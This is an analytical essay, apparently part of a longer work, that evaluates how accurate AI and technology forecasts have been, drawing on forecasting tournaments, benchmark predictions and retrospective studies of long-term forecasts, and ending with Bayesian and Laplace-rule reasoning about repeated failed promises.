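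The best model then solved about 7 percent of the problems in MATH. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and many considered a score above 20 percent extremely unlikely. The actual score was 50 percent. On MMLU, they expected a rise from 44 to 57 percent, but the best model reached 68 percent.

Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the other forecasters did. The results for July 2023 fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his own later forecasts, close to the middle of his predicted ranges. Two results are weak evidence, but he seems to have learned from the first year.

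The forecasting website Metaculus ran an AI progress tournament with 111 questions, not all of them about benchmarks. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and perhaps slightly overestimated economic measures such as the share prices of technology companies. Prieto found no bias in either direction across the 69 questions as a whole, but this overall result hides the opposite errors within it.

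### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, and argued with one another about their answers. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the AI results that occurred. QuALITY, the third benchmark, tests whether a model understands long passages of text.

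| What happened | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score is about 0.95 and the specialists' about 0.84, both very poor. The specialists still gave the actual result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did (8.6% ÷ 2.3%). Multiplying the corresponding ratios for all four rows gives about 65, which overstates the evidence that the specialists understood AI better because it treats the rows as independent. All four results depended on language models improving quickly, so someone who was wrong about that would have got the whole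 table wrong. The specialists' real advantage is probably much closer to the ratio for one row.

Both groups, by contrast, overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were evidently not cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median specialist expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

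Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about rare events that did not occur or figures that changed slowly, which favours such rules.

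The participants may have been even further off about cost, expecting the most expensive AI training run in 2030 to cost about $100–180 million. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the tournament was running, and its CEO, Sam Altman, later said it had cost more than $100 million. In 2023, Planned Obsolescence called the forecast a massive underestimate and expected a run to pass $1 billion by 2025.

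### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers what would happen by the end of the year, and 421 people answered. Many of them were AI professionals early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that also runs one of the benchmarks, compared the respondents' median forecasts with the results.

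| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
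| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect partly because two errors offset each other. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25 percent. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30 percent too low, and the median made afterwards was about 10 percent too high. The 25 percent came from OpenAI's own tests, whereas the final 40.7 percent came from Epoch AI's, which often give somewhat lower scores.

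Faults in the benchmark may explain some of the miss on SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 make up 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model would have struggled to score 88 percent legitimately, however well it could program. Before the audit, Epoch AI's writer had doubted that flawed problems explained the miss.

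Some forecasters thought companies would not want to publish high Cybench scores, because a model that did well might look dangerous. The underestimate of revenue is more surprising. The baseline forecasters saw was out of date, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. Even from that figure, the threefold growth that the bolder forecasters assumed would have brought the companies' revenue to only $19.2 billion, whereas it actually grew almost fivefold.

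People could also give a range that they were 80 percent sure contained the answer, and between 111 and 149 did so on each question. If they were well calibrated, about 80 percent of the ranges would contain the answer. The share was 86.6 percent on RE-Bench but only 57.7 percent on revenue, and it averaged about 77 percent over the seven questions. Even with hundreds of forecasters, seven questions provide only seven tests, because one surprising result makes most of the forecasters wrong together.

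The forecasters did less well on OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own models were. The median forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three rose, so the average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent every time.

### *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which companies automate AI research and soon build machines far beyond human ability. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that the story spread quickly and that people debated it in Washington, partly because its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given up a claim to $2 million of OpenAI shares to be free to criticise the company.

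AI 2027 gives dates for the events in its scenario, so readers can check its predictions. It predicted that AI agents would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score at the end of that year was 80.9 percent. It also predicted that they would reach 65 percent on OSWorld by mid-2025, which real systems did a few months late. The AI Futures Project graded the scenario's 2025 predictions in early 2026. It estimated that progress on the measurable ones was very roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace and judged most of the others to be on track.

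At that pace, the story's events would happen later, but not decades later. The story has AI surpass the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Dividing 23 by 0.65 gives about 35 months, which moves the date to March 2028. This estimate is crude because AI speeds up its own development in the story, and nothing measured in 2025 tested that feedback. If it proves weak, the delay could be much longer than a year.

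The result is weak evidence about the authors' calibration. Qubit notes that the group describes such documents as strategic scenarios, not prophecies. During the period that Epoch AI describes, co-author Eli Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031. He would therefore have expected events to happen later than in the scenario, as they have so far.

### The 2026 panel and the Metaculus dates

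The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. One question was about the "time horizon" measured by the research organisation METR, which is how long a skilled person needs for the software tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. At 80 percent success, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Eighteen days after the survey opened, METR added a model from Anthropic with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

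The median expert also gave an even chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, which is about 1.4 doublings from 3.1 hours. METR's long-run average is a doubling every seven months, so the horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027 if the trend continued. The experts' date requires a large slowdown, which they may have good reasons to expect.

Their forecasts of AGI were much later. The panel had to say whether, before 2100, most of its own members would agree that a commercial system could outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert thought this 80 percent likely and, if it happened, gave 2050 as the median year. Superforecasters said 2047. News reports can easily turn this into "experts expect AGI by 2050", but the probability of it by then is only about

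0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent.

The experts' overall chance would pass 50 percent at roughly 2057. (This is approximate, because medians from a group do not multiply exactly.)

Predictions of what a panel will say can also be mistaken for probabilities of the event itself. In an earlier round, the average expert answered 23 percent for a "rapid" scenario by 2030, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a probability. A blogger called titotal objected, and the institute's *Introducing LEAP* now explains that the experts had predicted what share of panellists would choose that scenario. If every expert thought rapid progress was almost impossible but expected a quarter of the panel to call the result rapid anyway, they would all answer 25 percent.

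Metaculus forecasters have given earlier dates for easier tests. One question is about a system that can pass a college entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences, play a video game and pass for human in conversation. According to Alexander, the expected date started at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, rose most of the way back, then fell again in April 2022 when Google described a larger language model. The expected date for a harder question, about a system that can also answer expert-level questions on any subject and assemble a Lego set, followed roughly the same pattern. Later in 2022 the forecasts were for the late 2020s or early 2030s. Such large swings in both directions suggest that the forecasters had little evidence to rely on.

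Even when a forecast gives a clear date for AGI, people can disagree about whether it came true, because the term is loosely defined. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers in which 22.3 percent said that AGI already exists and 3.9 percent said that nobody can build it. The poll is small, but it shows how widely researchers can disagree.

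### Which way the errors run

Forecasters mostly underestimated progress in language models between 2021 and 2023, much as Coulom had underestimated progress in Go. Simon and Minsky had erred in the opposite direction. Steinhardt's contest, the Metaculus tournament, the 2022 survey and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament all underestimated progress, but their errors were not independent. Two of them used the same benchmarks, and all four erred because few people foresaw how quickly language models would improve as companies made them larger.

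Other forecasts erred in the opposite direction or in both directions. Researchers expected robots and game-playing programs too soon, and Metaculus forecasters expected too much computing power. The 2025 forecasts were too high on one benchmark and too low on two, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. Moving every date in the same direction would not have improved all of these forecasts.

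We can learn even less about economic transformation from the benchmark record. A model can get a high score long before businesses have a product they can use, and Epoch AI cautions that RE-Bench tasks are much tidier than real AI research, which involves millions of lines of code. Forecasters who were nearly right about RE-Bench underestimated revenue by almost half. Still, the actual revenue of $30.4 billion a year is only about 0.1 percent of American output, which is hardly evidence of transformation.

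Short-term accuracy also does not show whose long-term view to trust. Two forecasters can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about what high scores will do to the economy. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about the risks to humanity by 2100.

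The 2026 panel addressed the economy and society more directly, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver on which electricity is a level 8 technology and agriculture level 9. On average, the experts gave AI a 35 percent chance of being at level 8 by 2040 and another 35 percent chance of being higher. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average forecast level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. These forecasts cannot be scored until 2040. Some evidence will come sooner, because forecasters in the 2022 tournament also made forecasts for 2030 of the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and of the share of American output from software and information services.

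## What scored collections of technology forecasts show

The recent AI tournaments have so far scored only forecasts covering a few years. To study longer ones, several researchers have gone back to old documents containing forecasts for ten, twenty or thirty years ahead. They scored every usable forecast in each document, including forgotten ones.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Albright had eight experts rate the whole list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002).

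*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how judges rated the forecasts on a five-point scale: "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?", the last meaning "What were they thinking?" About 45 percent of the forecasts had an average rating of "Okay" or better, which counted as accurate. The judges gave high marks to forecasts of computers in business and satellites that broadcast directly to homes, and the lowest marks to forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

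About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, but in every other field less than about half were. Albright thought this was because computing equipment was already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend. That worked in electronics because the trend continued. But the economist John Kay argues that anyone who had extended past trends in materials, transport or medicines from 1966 would have expected far more progress than occurred.

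Kahn and Wiener seem to have been very overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates behind the list, though it is unclear whether they meant that this many would come true. A second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, helps to settle the question. They called those "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", which means probabilities between about 17 and 83 percent. They must therefore have put the first hundred above 83 percent. If they gave each one 90 percent and 45 percent came true, their average Brier score was

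0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45,

much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 percent every time. In their defence, they also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

This study's main weakness is that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were, so it is hard to tell whether 45 percent is a poor score or a good one on a difficult list. Many of the forecasts were also vague, and the judges disagreed most about items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Still, the low score was probably not peculiar to these eight judges, because the futurist Andy Hines later graded the same list and got similar results.

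Americans who made predictions between 1890 and 1940 did about as well. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of their predictions had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise helped slightly at most, and expertise in the particular subject did not help. Predictions that things would stay the same were right about as often as predictions of change. Predictions about the effects of a technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, so forecasts of economic transformation call for extra caution.

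### Predicting whether and predicting when

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) studied forecasts that each named a date, whereas Kahn and Wiener gave one deadline for all of theirs. The researchers worked for a contractor that the US Defense Department had asked to measure how accurate such forecasts were. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), they checked 310 forecasts against what happened, and a 2012 extension of the project checked 1,055.

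Fye's team counted a forecast as a success if the event occurred within 30 percent of the promised interval, early or late. Simon's 1957 forecast that a computer would be chess champion in ten years, for example, would have counted if it had happened between 1964 and 1970. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the success rates as 38 to 39 percent for forecasts of up to ten years and 14 percent for longer ones. The longer forecasts did worse even though the rule allows an error of six years on a twenty-year forecast and only about seven months on a two-year one.

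The researchers compared nine features of the forecasts, including the technology, the country and the kind of publication. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, gave the most accurate dates. Forecasts based on expert opinion had the highest share of predicted events that eventually happened. Asking experts thus seems to work better for predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods work better for predicting when. Dostert's forecast fits this pattern, since he correctly predicted that machine translation would come but got the date wrong.

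Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to name a date that was too late as one that was too early. This finding, which seems to contradict the usual complaint that experts promise everything too soon, may depend on how they treated events that had not happened. Suppose that out of ten events, four came sooner than forecast, four came later, and two still have not happened although their forecast dates have passed. Nobody can calculate an error for the last two, so the measured errors split evenly even though six of the ten forecasts were too early.

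Carie Mullins, who had worked on that project, did a second one for Open Philanthropy, limited to forecasts of ten years or more. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) used sixteen documents, including *The Year 2000* and the RAND Delphi study of 1964. Her team extracted 769 forecasts about technology, the economy, population, energy and the environment. They rejected only eight as impossible to assess, some because they contained words like "perhaps", and managed to check 435.

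In this collection, forecasts that extended trends were again more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and forecasts about the economy were the least accurate. Forecasts looking more than twenty years ahead were no less accurate than ten-year forecasts. This is consistent with the earlier result because Mullins had no short forecasts for comparison. Accuracy may fall within the first decade and then level off.

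Muehlhauser, who commissioned this study, advised against drawing major conclusions from it. The team treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, which produced some strange results. A 1978 forecast put the share of working-age Canadian women who would be employed in 1990 at 55.2 percent. The true figure was 58.5 percent, which most people would call close. The team marked the forecast wrong because the share had already reached 55 percent in 1985, five years early, and the rule allowed an error of only 3.6 years. The study also included forecasts that do not predict the date of anything, such as one that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, and gave many of them a timing error of zero.

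### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, reported much better results for forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead. They collected 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five sources, including a novel, published between 1991 and 2000. Ten senior Army scientists scored each statement from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76.

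As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technology scored best. The 38 statements about sensors, command systems and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Statements about weapons aimed directly at a visible target, including lasers and electromagnetic guns, averaged only 0.50. Some of those statements contradicted one another. One author said that no ground vehicle or aircraft would carry laser weapons, while two others expected aircraft lasers able to destroy other aircraft.

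The overall score is high partly because of how Kott and Perconti defined success. They counted a statement as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in a developed country had a system that had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use. No army had to adopt it, and it could have appeared at any time before the deadline. If someone predicted in 1996 that a certain drone would exist in 2020, and engineers had it working in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct, but Fye's team would count it as wrong because the drone came fifteen years early and their rule allowed only about seven.

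| Study | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wise | The prediction had come true or was in the process of doing so | Less than half |
| Albright | Judges agreed that the innovation had appeared by 2000 | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues, up to 10 years ahead | The event happened within 30% of the promised interval | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues, 11 years or more | The same | 14% |
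| Kott and Perconti | A working system existed somewhere by 2020 | 76% (average score) |

The forecasters may therefore have been no better than those in the other studies. Kott and Perconti also made scoring easier by dropping the vaguest statements and removing qualifications, so that "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available". Removing the qualifications hid how sure the forecasters had been.

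The authors think their study's most serious limitation is that it did not count the technologies nobody predicted. A forecaster who named three safe developments and missed everything important could still score 100 percent. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives wireless telephony as an example of a technology whose success surprised even some of its promoters.

### Testing trends on 53 technologies

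Trend extrapolation, which extends a measured series into the future, is easier to test because nobody has to interpret a forecast's wording. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for products ranging from transistors and solar panels to beer. From every possible starting year, they forecast later costs using only the costs known by then, and compared the forecasts with what happened. This gave them 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years ahead.

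Their method assumes that costs fall by a steady percentage on average, with a random shock each year. To make a forecast, they took the average yearly change over the previous *m* years and assumed it would continue. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error after *τ* years (measured on the logarithm of the cost) is proportional to

*τ* + *τ*²/*m*.

The first term grows because each year adds another permanent shock. The second grows because the forecast repeats any small error in the estimated average change every year. Farmer and Lafond mostly used *m* = 5, which makes the sum of the two terms 1.2 after one year, 30 after ten and 100 after twenty. The typical error is proportional to the square root of that sum, so it is about five times as large after ten years as after one, and about nine times as large after twenty.

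The real errors grew with time much as this formula predicts, but were larger overall. Assuming that part of each year's shock carries over into the next gave a good match. Forecasts of up to eleven years showed no significant tendency to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Beyond that, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, though there were fewer long series to test.

Even a very regular trend can leave wide uncertainty, as solar panel prices show. They had fallen about 10 percent a year since 1980, reaching 82 cents per watt in 2013. Extending the trend to 2030 gives a price of about 15 cents, but the paper's method gives a 95 percent chance that the price will be between about 2 cents and $1.20, and about a 5 percent chance that panels will cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. By 2024, Chinese factories were selling panels for roughly 10 cents a watt, well below the central forecast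 of about 27 cents for that year but within the expected range.

These results make trend extrapolation look a little more accurate than it was, because Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive, and a forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave it out.

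Forecasters can also relate cost to the total number of units produced, on the theory that manufacturers learn by making things. This rule, Wright's law, forecasts about as well as extending the cost trend over time. But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that the two methods usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount, so when both give the same date, the second forecast adds little evidence for it.

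Many published extrapolations have never been tested in a comparable way. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2023), Tsai, Berleant and colleagues searched for research on extending technology trends and found 5,498 articles. They read 327 in full, and only 25 met their standards, which included describing the data clearly and testing the forecast on results held back from the model.

A good trend can also lead to bad predictions when forecasters use it to predict something else. Dan Luu, a programmer who graded the records of well-known futurists, rated Ray Kurzweil's predictions 7 percent accurate, although Kurzweil relied heavily on exponential trends. Farmer and Lafond used past costs to predict future costs, but someone who uses the cost of computing to predict when people will have a product also has to guess how much computing it needs, whether anything else is missing and whether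 people will want it. The triple product was a poor guide to the date of a fusion power station for the same reason.

### The 15-to-25-year pattern in AI predictions

In a 2012 study, Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 AI predictions. They could not score most of them because the dates were still in the future, so they looked for patterns instead. More than a third of the forecasters expected AI in 15 to 25 years, and experts and non-experts seemed equally likely to favour that range. In a separate test, Armstrong and Sotala found no evidence for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before they would otherwise die.

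The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each person had arrived at a prediction, and they agreed that they had made an error. Their study is therefore not evidence that non-experts predict the arrival of AI as well as experts do. The predicted dates still differed by decades, so most of them must be wrong.

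The 15-to-25-year pattern is also weaker than it looks. Muehlhauser examined a later version of the collection, with 65 forecasts, and says about 70 percent of them came from three groups: the 18 from the 1990s futurists, the 23 from one series of interviews, and 5 from the earliest AI scientists. He also counted 29 from other people, but this is probably a misprint for 19, since the four counts add up to 75. The first three add up to 46, which is about 70 percent of 65 but only 61 percent of 75.

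Showing that AI always seems about twenty years away would require many forecasts from each of several decades, but more than a third of this collection comes from interviews in 2011 and 2012. If most of the interviewees expected AI around 2030, that shows what one group thought at one time, as a survey would. The people who assembled the collection worked for MIRI, which had close ties to the 1990s futurists and had created the website that published most of the interviews. Muehlhauser suspects that people who knew more machine-learning researchers would have found quite different forecasts.

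### Remembering the dramatic failures

Selection bias can be much worse when nobody searches for forecasts systematically. Suppose experts make 100 forecasts, of which 60 come true roughly on time, 30 come true a few years late and 10 fail dramatically. Most people forget the 90 that came true, but journalists repeat the 10 failures for decades.

| Outcome | Forecasts made | Share remembered | Forecasts remembered |
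|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly on time | 60 | 5% | 3 |
| A few years late | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| Dramatic failure | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Total | 100 | | 15 |

Experts were wrong in 40 percent of all the forecasts, but they seem to be wrong 80 percent of the time because 12 of the 15 forecasts people remember were late or failed. Dramatic failures make up only 10 percent of all the forecasts but 60 percent of the remembered ones.

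The list would also be a poor guide to which of two fields forecasts better. Suppose experts in a second field did far worse, with only 20 forecasts on time, 70 late and the same 10 dramatic failures. People would remember 1, 7 and 9 of these, so 16 of the 17 remembered forecasts, or 94 percent, would be wrong. The second field's real error rate would be double the first's, at 80 percent instead of 40, but its apparent rate would be only 94 percent instead of 80.

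Writers can reinforce this bias by how they present a list. Gregory Benford and the editors of Popular Mechanics titled their collection of the magazine's predictions from 1902 to 1969 *The Future That Never Was*. Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, points out that only some of them failed.

Scoring every forecast in a document avoids this problem but leaves a milder one, because somebody still has to choose the documents. Albright chose a famous book. Open Philanthropy chose reports that seemed careful and serious, so the forecasts Mullins scored may be more accurate than a typical forecaster's.

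### What the old records can support

Muehlhauser looked for evidence about forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that it was hard to learn much from the old ones. Open Philanthropy published his seven reasons in 2019. Two of them, vague wording and missing probabilities, also make it hard to judge the individual promises of the 1950s and 1960s.

Even a precise forecast can be difficult to check. One forecast from 1967 was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. Mullins's team found two sources for the actual figure, but the sources disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since nobody planned to check their answers, and even the groups behind the best-known studies apparently never checked them.

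A score also means little without a comparison, because anyone can get a high score by predicting near-certainties, such as that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. Fye's team and Mullins compared their forecasters with random guessing, but Muehlhauser did not find their versions of a random guess convincing. Without a good comparison, the finding that forecasters "beat chance" is weak evidence of skill.

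It is also hard to tell why one method did better than another, because nobody assigned the methods at random. People can extend a trend only where someone has measured one, and those subjects may be easier to predict, so asking experts might work just as well on the same questions. Muehlhauser's last reason is that today's forecasters may differ from past ones, for example because some have practised giving calibrated probabilities.

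The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking experts precise questions about politics and economics and having them answer in probabilities. He found a fairly small decline in accuracy over longer periods, though people often cite him for the claim that experts do little better than chance beyond five years. The experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on questions about events one or two years ahead, and by about 16 on questions that mostly looked three to five years ahead. Their ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones fell by about a fifth. Only a few of his ten-year forecasts had come due, and none of the questions were about inventions. The results are therefore weak evidence about technology, but they are a reason to doubt that accuracy always collapses after a few years.

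The best-supported finding is that people can usefully extend a cost trend for about a decade. Farmer and Lafond had precise forecasts, stated probabilities and measured outcomes, so most of Muehlhauser's objections do not apply to their work. Their result covers only technologies whose costs were already falling, and it concerns costs, not the timing of inventions.

There is also fairly good evidence that exact dates more than ten years away are usually wrong. It comes mainly from the 14 percent success rate in Fye's study, and vague wording would have to explain a great many of the misses to overturn that conclusion. But neither Fye's team nor Mullins found that forecasters consistently named dates too early, and Kahn and Wiener's overconfidence is only one example. Even if unfulfilled forecasts hide some excess optimism, these studies give no reliable number of years to add to a new forecast.

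Forecasts about computers did better than others in three of the studies, but that is not a good reason on its own to trust AI forecasts more. Fye's team could not explain the difference, and Albright's explanation applies only where there is a steady trend to extend. Simon and Minsky had no such trend when they made their forecasts about computers.

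## How much a record of failed forecasts should change a probability

Suppose a group of experts announces that it will solve an old problem within five years, and people in the same field have made and broken that promise before. A reader estimating the chance of success knows that the experts made the promise and that nobody has solved the problem despite years of trying. These two facts change the probability in different ways, though people who cite the 1954 translation forecast tend to treat them as one.

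### The promise as evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Say the reader gave the problem a 10 percent chance of a solution within five years before she heard the promise. Say also that experts promise success in 80 percent of cases where it is near and in 40 percent of cases where it is not. Among 1,000 such problems, 100 are within five years of a solution, and experts promise one for 80 of them. They also promise one for 360 of the other 900. The probability that a promised solution really is near is therefore

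80 ÷ (80 + 360) ≈ 18 percent.

These experts break 82 percent of their promises, yet a reader who hears one should nearly double her estimate.

Now suppose the experts promise success in 80 percent of cases whether or not it is near. They make 800 promises and break 90 percent of them. Only 80 come true, so the probability stays at 10 percent. A critic who counted only broken promises would find the two groups about equally bad, although only the first group's promises carry information. To tell the groups apart, he would have to know how often each promises success when it is near and how often when it is far away. He can't learn that from a list of broken promises, because it leaves out the times when experts said they expected no solution soon.

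The reader can still use a bad record to judge which group her experts belong to. Suppose she starts out thinking the two groups are equally likely. When success is far away, the uninformative group is twice as likely to promise it, so each broken promise doubles the odds that her experts belong to that group. After three broken promises, the odds are 8 to 1 if the promises were independent. A new promise would have raised her estimate to about 13 percent before she knew the record, but now raises it to only 10.5 percent. More broken promises would bring the figure closer to 10 percent but never below it, because neither group is more likely to promise success when it is far away than when it is near.

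So a poor record can make a promise worthless, but for the promise to count against success, experts would have to make it more often when success is far away. If they promised it in 40 percent of near cases and 80 percent of distant ones, the probability would fall to

40 ÷ (40 + 720) ≈ 5 percent.

A team close to success may keep quiet, as DeepMind did about its Go match with Fan Hui, and a team in trouble may promise more to keep its funding. But anyone who lowers a probability estimate because of a promise needs evidence that this pattern is common. The scored collections of old forecasts can't provide that evidence because they leave out the occasions when people declined to make a forecast.

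If promises are informative, the absence of a promise is too. In the original example, experts make no promise for 20 of the near problems and 540 of the distant ones, so when they make no promise, the chance that success is near is only about 4 percent.

Several promises are separate evidence only to the extent that they are independent. If five teams from the informative group promised success independently, the probability would rise from 10 percent to 78 percent. But teams in one field read the same papers and talk to the same funders. If they are repeating one another's optimism, five promises may raise the probability little more than one would.

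### Years of failure as evidence

The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if she knows only that it has risen every day so far. His answer also works for a run of failures. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and begin by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This starting assumption is called a flat prior. The chance of failing *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a long run of failures makes high values of *p* much less likely than low ones. Averaging over all the values gives the chance of success in the next year:

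∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1 ÷ (*n* + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The result is the same as if the reader had seen one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before the real trials began. Philosophers and statisticians have attacked and defended this rule ever since, a dispute that Zabell (1989) uses to examine how far probability can explain learning from experience.

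Laplace's rule works badly when there is no natural way to divide the evidence into trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) describes two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives a 67 percent chance of no earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 52 percent. They have the same evidence but reach different answers because a flat prior over the chance of an earthquake per decade is a different assumption from a flat prior over the chance per year.

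Dividing time into smaller and smaller trials removes the difficulty. Let *r* be a constant yearly rate of success, so that the chance of *T* years without success is e^(−*rT*). If every positive rate is equally likely at the start, the chance of another *t* years without success is

∫ e^(−*r*(*T* + *t*)) d*r* ÷ ∫ e^(−*rT*) d*r* = *T* ÷ (*T* + *t*),

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. The chance of success within the next *t* years is therefore *t* ÷ (*T* + *t*), whatever unit of time one uses.

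A contributor to *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, an online discussion, noticed that an argument by the physicist J. Richard Gott leads to almost the same formula. Gott's argument assumes that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the total wait, and it doesn't need a rate of success. On that assumption, there is a 50 percent chance that the present falls in the first half of the wait, and so a 50 percent chance that the remaining wait is longer than the wait so far.

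For machine translation, it is natural to start counting in 1949, the year of Warren Weaver's memorandum. This count assumes that the rough technical translations of the 1960s were not a success. By 1966, when the ALPAC report came out, researchers had gone 17 years without success, so the rule gave a 5/22, or 23 percent, chance of success in the next five years. By 2006 they had gone 57 years, and the chance was 5/62, or 8 percent. In April of that year Google launched its free service, which many people would count as success. Events with an 8 percent chance sometimes happen, so this doesn't refute the rule. But the estimate had been falling for decades while the computers and digital text needed for success were accumulating.

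In 1954, only five years had passed since Weaver's memorandum, so the formula gives an even chance of success within five more. By that measure, Dostert's forecast of "five, perhaps three years" would have been reasonable. Sevilla and Erdil warn, however, that the rule gives poor guidance in cases like this, when the record of failure is still short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

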